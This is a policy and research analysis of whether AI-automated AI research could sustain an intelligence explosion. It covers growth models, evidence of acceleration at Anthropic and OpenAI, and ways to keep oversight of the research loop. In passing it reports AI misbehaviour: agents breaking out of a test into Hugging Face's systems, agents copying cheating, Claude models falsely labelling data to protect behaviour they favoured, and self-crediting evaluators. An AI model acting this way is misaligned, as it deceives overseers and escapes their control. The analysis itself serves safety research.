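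Competition has pushed developers strongly towards general models and fewer approvals, but much less towards a single agent with an unlimited goal. Safeguards that add little burden, such as narrow permissions and separate roles, have a reasonable chance of surviving in the market. Requiring approval for every step is burdensome, and will probably survive only where mistakes are serious or the law requires it. AI laboratories have an especially strong reason to drop it from their own research, which involves many small steps and where most mistakes result only in a failed experiment. Even Drexler expected people to guide and monitor that research from outside its central loop.

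## How strong is the evidence that AI research could feed on itself?

Part of the case for putting deployment first is that an intelligence explosion is speculative. An explosion depends on three separate claims: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up can sustain itself, and that a self-sustaining speed-up would lead to superintelligence. There is now good evidence for the first claim, much weaker evidence for the second, and no direct evidence either way on the third.

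### When does progress accelerate?

Economists usually study the question with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, A is software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Research labour L raises A at the rate

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the next 10% improvement takes as much work as the last one. The higher β is, the more work each further 10% takes.

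Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the laboratory's stock of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, which equals c · A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r exceeds 1, stays exponential if r equals 1, and slows down if r is less than 1.

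For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months, and treat the growth rate as constant within each doubling. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | about 45 months |
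| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.2 months | about 84 months |

With r at 1.2, efficiency would in theory become infinite after about 90 months. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, and for the first few years it would look like ordinary progress speeding up a little. Fitting years of progress into months takes a higher r or a faster start. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.4, r is 2 and ten doublings take about 23 months. If the first doubling takes one month instead of six, all the times in the table shrink to a sixth, and even an r of 0.8 produces a thousandfold gain in 14 months. So a very fast burst is possible even with r below 1, if automating research greatly speeds it up at the start.

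History gives only a rough idea of r. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers. In AI, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, but developers greatly increased their staff and computing power over the same period. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take software efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year, which puts r at about 1, the boundary. One of the estimates they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2 with the same growth in effort.

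### Chips, experiments and data

The model treats labour as the only input to research, but real laboratories also need computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to the final training of models and the rest to experiments.

If a laboratory with enough chips for 100 experiments a week went from 1,000 AI researchers to 10,000, it would have far more ideas but could still test only 100 of them a week. Progress would speed up to the extent that the extra researchers chose better experiments or found ways to make them smaller. How far labour can replace experiments in this way is one of the main disputes about an intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour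 and computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

Fixed computing power may also limit what a better algorithm can do, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until the laboratory buys more chips.

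AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others. If half the cost of training goes on steps that AI can't make cheaper, making all the other steps free only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, an acceleration that ends unless AI begins to help with the remaining steps. A shortage of good data could have a similar effect.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the basic model combines. A more capable AI can take over more research tasks, while a more efficient one lets the same chips run more copies. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%. If extra work on one task also can't make up for too little on another, the laboratory can do at most ten times as much research, however many copies it runs. Greater capability raises that limit, but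 the laboratory needs more copies to get near it. Sustained acceleration therefore requires AI to keep becoming both more capable and more efficient.

Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, so a laboratory's computing power doesn't stay fixed. This makes acceleration easier to sustain, though at a slower pace, because factories and power stations take time to build. Local opposition can also stop construction, as it did for at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

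In METR's July 2026 note on the paper, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The bottlenecks are good reasons to doubt that an explosion is inevitable, but nobody has shown that they would prevent one.

### What Anthropic has measured

The most detailed public figures on AI research automation come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

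Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it is based on lines of code, not their value. But METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers can do.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the AI was worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was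 somewhat lower than fourfold. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. These results show a very large improvement in one part of the research process within a year. However, the numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

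Choosing what to investigate is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest what to do next. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models had become better at catching mistakes, but this test doesn't show that they had better judgement than the researchers.

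In another experiment, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

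Anthropic later reported that Claude was doing 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1%. This figure is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than a count of lines of code. But nearly three-quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement, and those tasks may determine the overall pace. Anthropic has already found that its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

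### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

These figures describe tasks and individual workers, but METR tried to measure the effect on the whole company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

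METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's speed to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported signs that it might do so soon.

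The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned", but METR says it took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

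Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Its unpublished risk report gave a central estimate slightly under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

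The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that the acceleration may have come from reasoning models and had little to do with AI assistance. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have received the same boost a year later.

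The size and shape of the two changes make this a serious alternative. It also fits two of METR's own findings. The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers, and factors other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is about the current acceleration and relies on evidence that outsiders haven't seen. Even so, the doubts are mostly about how much of the doubling AI caused. It would be surprising if AI had no effect, since the same company's models now write most of its code and can run experiments for hours.

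### OpenAI's pretraining record

A paper published in December 2025 found no break in AI scaling trends, which suggested that no explosion had begun. Developers have since released data that show two breaks. One is the change at Anthropic, which began in October 2025 but is clearest in scores the company had not published when the paper came out. The other is in OpenAI's record of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

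In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements of log-perplexity, or loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that has produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain at each step as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the recent model.

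Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure partly reflects how little progress OpenAI made in the years before. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out within about a year of each other, yet the improvement between them equals more than three years of progress at the earlier fitted rate, so progress must have been very slow for some of that earlier period. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the fast decline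 is OpenAI catching up and will slow once the company has used up its backlog of ideas. Another year of data should help show which explanation is right.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

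The reverse can happen too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that pretraining has recently improved quickly, but not much evidence about whether AI caused the improvement. Other evidence suggests that AI's role at OpenAI is growing. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Pachocki thinks that fundamental advances in pretraining could start coming in rapid succession as soon as 2027, as they recently have in mathematics.

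### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

A laboratory that adopts a useful tool may double its research speed and then stay at that speed. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues without extra staff or chips because each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster.

People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they define it differently. METR's July note points out that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for full automation. By the broad definition, which this report uses, it has clearly begun at Anthropic. Finding out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration requires measuring it.

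Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to measure it. The basic model assumes that research labour grows exactly in step with software efficiency. They replace this assumption with two quantities that laboratories could estimate, and find that an acceleration sustains itself if

r × (extra research effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of software efficiency) > 1

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. One unit of software efficiency (an improvement of about 2.7 times, or one step on a natural logarithmic scale) has historically been worth about 6.5 points. With r at 1, each point must therefore increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the acceleration would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15%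 more productive.

The paper then roughly estimates the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If staff have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggests, each point has added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% a point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive. The paper concludes that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but was getting stronger.

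This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, in which case 9% is too high an estimate of the feedback. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added much more than the early ones. The result also depends heavily on r. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as in the highest estimate they list, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Because changing one uncertain input changes the answer, the calculation can't settle the matter, but it does show which data laboratories should publish.

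METR's assessment of Anthropic came out two months after that version of the paper. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who has modelled such feedback loops for years, concluded that AI would fully automate AI research much sooner than he had expected, but he became only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about that bottleneck. A shortage could still develop later, which Davidson had always considered more plausible. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

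Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Public data don't yet show compounding. nostalgebraist observes that Anthropic's scores rose along a roughly straight line before the change in 2025 and along a steeper straight line afterwards. A self-sustaining acceleration would produce a curve that kept getting steeper. A year of noisy scores might not reveal a gentle curve, but the scores fit a single increase in speed just as well. Anthropic's staff and computing power also grew during that year, so we can't tell from its record what AI would have achieved without them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities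 are getting harder to measure, which may delay any clear answer.

### Would it lead to superintelligence?

An acceleration could sustain itself and still leave AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. They expect a near-term acceleration to be strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and progress to be slower in less self-contained fields. The recent results in mathematics fit this pattern. But a narrow system might discover a better way for AI to learn, which would then improve its other abilities.

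Salvaggio argues that the evidence for self-improvement comes mostly from problems with checkable answers, because developers train their models on such problems and test them on similar ones. Research also requires people to choose questions and to recognize when an approach has failed. He cites a 2026 experiment that gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could build the software for a study, but they persisted with approaches that were obviously failing and made poor use of feedback. Salvaggio also expects copies of one model to converge on the same ideas.

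The experiment is good evidence that those agents couldn't replace a research team, but weaker evidence about later agents, because Claude has improved quickly on Anthropic's tests of research work. Salvaggio's concern about convergence applies to a laboratory that leaves copies of one model to work entirely alone. People can still suggest new research directions, and experiments produce information that no copy had before.

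An older objection is that rewriting its own code can help an AI use its data better, but can't give it information that the data don't contain. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall argues this by modeling an intelligent agent as a Bayesian reasoner, which predicts the world by updating its beliefs as it receives data. He concludes that self-modification alone could not produce the runaway gain that Bostrom feared, and that people should worry more about who controls data and storage.

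Benthall's limit holds for a closed system, but AI laboratories run experiments, collect data from users and generate practice problems whose answers a computer can check. His model also doesn't show how much an AI could improve with the data it already has. People learn to do research from far less text than a language model is trained on, which suggests there is plenty of room for improvement. His argument is more convincing for subjects such as medicine, where new information comes slowly.

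Forecasters disagree widely about whether and when AI research will feed on itself. In an August 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the combined growth rate of computing power and software efficiency would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may nearly automate it by the end of that year.

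Some well-informed forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This underestimate is a reason to distrust confident predictions that nothing unusual will happen soon, but it doesn't show that the most dramatic extrapolations are correct.

In a METR note from February 2026, Kwa described a simple model in which 99% of AI research is automated in about 2032, a later date than Todd's extrapolation gives. Automation on that scale would not alone prove that the acceleration could sustain itself. But Kwa's forecast came before most of the 2026 evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI, and even 2032 would leave safety researchers little more than five years to prepare.

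## What would this focus miss if progress accelerated sharply?

The case for studying architecture and deployment assumes that people will see AI systems fail and then build better ones. People who expect a fast takeoff think that sharp acceleration could undermine this assumption in four ways. Developers might have too little time to learn from each failure. The most dangerous systems might never leave the companies that built them. AI might redesign an architecture that people had judged safe. A small lead might become decisive before anyone could respond.

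### Too little time to learn

Suppose a company discovers that its agents copy one another's cheating, and it needs six months to find the cause and develop, test and install a fix. If progress is ten times faster than usual, its models will have advanced by the equivalent of five ordinary years when the fix arrives, rather than six months. A fix designed for the language models of late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would be of little use at the end of 2026. To keep up as well as it does at the ordinary pace, the company would have to finish in about 18 days.

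In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and twenty others consider a scenario in which AI progress becomes ten times faster. According to Dong's Chinese account of the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, this could happen within about a year and a half if companies fully automated AI research and returns to research stayed near the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that past data suggest. A year's progress would then take about five weeks.

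Some evidence takes time to gather however fast the researchers work. Drexler's fleet of 100,000 self-driving cars covers about a billion miles a year, so the manufacturer would still see a once-in-a-million-miles situation about 100 times if each version of the software lasted only five weeks. But a once-in-a-billion-miles situation would occur about once a year, so the manufacturer would replace roughly nine in ten versions before seeing how they handled it.

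Safety researchers at Google DeepMind accept much of this argument. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop, which would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to problems. Their plan covers only some aspects of recursive improvement. It leaves for later work both goal drift (changes in what a system pursues as it develops) and the new risks that superintelligence would bring.

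The plan relies on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They expect no large jump in AI's general capabilities as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Progress may be very fast in calendar time, but researchers can still test their safeguards at each level of capability before the next one arrives. This works only if safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, so Shah and colleagues expect that they may have to hand more safety research to AI.

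That helps with the parts of the work that AI can do. If agents cut five of the company's six months to almost nothing, but people still need a month to agree on the fix, the company is too slow, because it has only 18 days. The agents' work also has to be reliable, and the solution Anthropic's agents found in the experiment on weak supervisors did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The shortage of time is a strong argument against waiting for failures and then fixing them, but a much weaker one against building safeguards in advance. A company that already keeps its research agents off the internet doesn't need a new rule for every model, though it does need to check that the barrier still holds. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that developers put robust technical safeguards in place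 before they automate AI research. It also suggests monitoring for early signs of an explosion.

### Systems that never leave the company

Rules that take effect at public release do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Suppose a company uses a new model for its own research for four months and then tests it for release. If research is moving at ten times the ordinary pace, the model has by then contributed to more than three years' worth of ordinary progress, and the company may already have a successor. The tests come too late to affect the model's most important use, and if the company never releases the model, they may never happen.

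OpenAI, for example, did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Companies are also handing more of the work of producing such models to AI. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments that people direct.

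A company may even restrict other people's use of its models for AI research while continuing its own. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how much Claude would help with frontier AI development, because recent models could speed up their own development. Willison quotes an objection from the programmer Jeremy Howard, who wants to open up recursive self-improvement rather than slow it down. Howard argued that if the company with the best model thinks the world should slow down, it should also prevent its own staff from using the model for frontier AI development. Otherwise, in his view, the frontier still advances and the company gains power over everyone else.

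This is a good reason not to make public release the trigger for safety rules, but it doesn't count against studying deployment. A company's private research agents have a task, access, users and oversight, just as a commercial product does, and researchers can study all four. Customers, journalists and independent researchers find many of the faults in public products, but they can't observe agents used only inside a laboratory. Outsiders will learn about those agents only if the company tells them or the law gives someone the right to inspect them.

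### Architectures that change

A safety assessment applies to a system as it was when assessed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can change either its model or its scaffold, which is everything around the model, such as its memory and tools. Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, while model changes take longer and are more lasting.

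Suppose a company approves a research agent partly because it forgets everything between jobs, and then asks it to improve its own success rate. The agent starts keeping a file of useful tricks. The model hasn't changed, but the agent now has a permanent memory and can carry a bad habit from one job to the next, as Vaid's agents did when they continued in the same conversation.

A change in the models themselves could make a safeguard useless. If automated researchers discovered a more efficient kind of model that didn't reason in words, OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning might stop working, even if nobody had changed the agents' permissions.

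So far, AI systems have made only modest changes to themselves. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself. The later versions also did better on tasks they had not seen, but there was no evidence that they were better at making further improvements. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, though only in limited settings. The worry about changing architectures therefore mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet.

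One answer is to prevent the agent from changing some parts of the system. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) ranks the risk of self-improvement by what the agent changes. Revising an answer carries little risk, and adding to memory slightly more. The risk rises as the agent changes its skills, then its prompts and planning rules, then its model's weights. It is highest when the agent changes the procedure that finds and judges future improvements, because a fault there can affect every later change.

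Yang would treat the agent as an untrusted source of proposals. It could suggest changes to many parts of itself but could not alter its permissions, its evaluator, the audit records or the shutdown mechanism. In high-risk cases, these would be kept on a separate computer. The evaluator would accept a new version only if it did better on tasks the agent had not seen and met a safety threshold. If the evaluation was uncertain or the records were incomplete, the system would refuse the change.

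Yang proposes this design but reports no implementation of it. An evaluator would also have to be extremely accurate, because faster research means more changes to check. If each accepted change had a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the evaluator missed, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such fault after 100 changes. Yang's design includes a record of the last version known to be good, so the company could go back to it, but only if someone noticed the fault.

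### A small lead

Suppose two companies are three months apart, and each becomes ten times as fast once AI can do all its research. The leader makes two and a half years of ordinary progress in the three months before its rival reaches that level. The rival is then still three months behind, but three months now represents ten times as much progress as before. If the rival can't automate its research at all, perhaps because it has too few chips, it will be nearly five years of ordinary progress behind six months after the leader automates.

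Who gains such a lead depends partly on what drives the acceleration. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* expects an explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If AI also had to improve chip technology, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would probably share that power. If it had to expand the whole industrial base, China and the Gulf states might play a larger part.

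Safe architecture offers little protection against this. A company could isolate its research agents, test them thoroughly and give them only bounded tasks, and still use their research to dominate its rivals or defy its government. Developers can reduce the danger somewhat by training AI to refuse illegal orders, including those from the company's own executives. GovAI's paper recommends ensuring that AI follows the law, and giving citizens and the branches of government the means to detect and contest unlawful uses. But these measures work only if someone outside the company can check them, and they don't limit what the company can legally do with its lead.

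### Can people oversee the research from outside?

In reply to the concern that competition will push people out of AI research and make it less safe, Drexler's report distinguishes three kinds of human involvement. Participation means acting within the research process, which may delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things like information flows and resource use so that people can intervene. Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow research down, because they can happen outside the inner research loop.

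For example, a laboratory's agents might run 1,000 experiments every night. If a researcher had to approve each one, the agents would spend most of their time waiting. But they could run at full speed if a researcher reviewed the results and set the aims each morning, while a security team watched the network for unusual traffic. Drexler adds that basic research produces algorithms and tools, which need not affect the world directly. Most of the risk comes from applications, which developers build outside the loop and can spend more time on.

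The July incident partly supports this reply. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring software would have raised the alarm before the agents reached Hugging Face, and this kind of monitoring need not delay experiments. But the agents broke into another company's systems while only taking a test inside a laboratory, so research can affect the outside world if the barriers around it fail.

Outside oversight also has to keep up with the research. If managers review the direction of research every three months, each review would cover two and a half years' worth of progress at ten times the ordinary pace. Discussing strategic decisions, Drexler suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could choose quickly from a menu of excellent options. That person would formally remain in charge but would depend heavily on whoever wrote the menu.

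The difficulty is greatest when AI also evaluates the results and chooses what to study next, because people need reliable results to give useful guidance. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models often gave false labels to protect behaviour they approved of. A model that evaluates training data in a real laboratory would be in a similar position, and the scores people saw would already reflect its preferences.

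Evaluators can also go wrong without any such preference. Huxiu's review describes Meta-Rewarding, in which a model judges its own judgements, and reports that the model gradually shifted towards high scores. It also describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules and learned to credit itself falsely with discoveries. According to Ren and colleagues, EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. In Drexler's terms, that user was participating in the research, so EURISKO is not an example of successful oversight from outside.

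Drexler's reply is strongest for the kind of automation he had in mind. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on his Substack, gives the example of automatic differentiation. Researchers once derived the training equations for each new family of neural networks by hand, until software took over. That sped up the field, but people still decided which networks to build and whether they were any good. If AI takes over those decisions too, people can remain outside the loop and still have very little control over it.

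### The research loop is also a deployment

Proponents of this focus can reply that automated AI research has its own architecture and deployment. A company connects models to tools, memory and computing power, gives them permissions and a task, and decides who will oversee them. Proponents want to study these same features in every other AI system. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion therefore has a strong reason to study deployment, starting with the AI laboratories.

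This approach also helps with a disagreement about what companies are doing now. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see something as mundane as replacing paper with spreadsheets. Either description could apply to the same model, depending on which parts of the research it does and whether anyone checks its work before the next step.

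The research loop has five main stages, or links. A link is closed when AI does the work of that stage and passes on the result without waiting for a person.

| Stage | What AI does when the link is closed | What could go wrong | How people can keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chooses what to research next | Research moves away from what people want, including safety | People set the objectives and divide the computing power |
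| Experiment | Writes and runs code without approval | Agents leave the test environment or take extra resources | Isolated computers, fixed budgets and complete logs |
| Evaluation | Judges whether a result is good | Cheating or a shared blind spot counts as progress | Hidden tests and an evaluator that the agents can't change |
| Training | Uses the results to train the next model | The next model learns from whatever the evaluator missed | People approve the data and rewards before a large training run |
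| Release | Puts the new model to work as a researcher | A faulty model helps design its own successor | A minimum testing period, with the old version ready to return |

Automating a single step of AI research may be fairly safe. Suppose an agent that is free to run experiments reports a large improvement, but got it by exploiting a leak in the test. If an independent evaluator repeats the work on hidden tests, the improvement disappears and the laboratory has lost a day's computing. If an AI evaluator accepts the result but a person reviews the training data, that person may still catch the error.

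The danger is much greater when evaluation, training and release are all closed. The false result then becomes training data, and the next model learns that exploiting tests works. That model could also become more deceptive in other settings, since the cheating models that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied became more deceptive in unrelated tests. The laboratory then uses the new model as a researcher to design and judge the following one.

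Evaluation is the most important stage to keep independent, because the checks at every other stage rely on it. It is also the stage companies have the best commercial reason to protect. Wen identifies feedback quality and independent validation as central constraints on self-improvement, so a laboratory that lets its agents grade themselves may waste computing power on improvements that aren't real. But a company with a very accurate performance test can still have a poor safety test. Good tests also have limits, and Huxiu's review reports that hidden tests reduced AIDE²'s cheating but did not eliminate it.

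The step from training to release matters because it affects how fast the feedback loop can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date, as it does in some economic models, unless the time needed for each pass through the loop (the "generation time") rapidly approaches zero. A required two-week test of every new model would therefore rule out that kind of growth.

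Such a rule would still allow very rapid progress. With a minimum wait of two weeks between generations, a laboratory could complete 26 generations in a year. If each generation doubled the efficiency of its software, the total gain would be about 67-million-fold. Physical limits would probably prevent a gain that large, but the calculation shows that the wait has to be long enough for people to do useful work, mainly checking the new model for faults before it starts designing its successor.

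### Thresholds for different configurations

If some configurations of the loop are much riskier than others, safety rules could depend on the configuration. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, takes up this idea in a series that began in late 2026. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is developing guidance with companies and researchers. Its team reports broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

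Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese commentary, proposes a five-level scale for regulation. Ordinary help with research would need no extra rules. A system that automatically optimizes for a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. One that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure would have limited access to resources, and outsiders would have to test it. A system that does most of the research would need a special licence and continuous auditing. At the highest level, complete recursive self-improvement, governments would in principle ban unsupervised development and assess every experiment jointly with other countries.

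On this scale, Anthropic is probably above the second level but short of the fourth, since Claude does about a quarter of the company's research with only high-level supervision. The commentary criticises proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic for starting from what a model can do and not regulating the separate parts of the loop. The criticism is reasonable because the same model can assist a programmer in one team and run most of the research in another.

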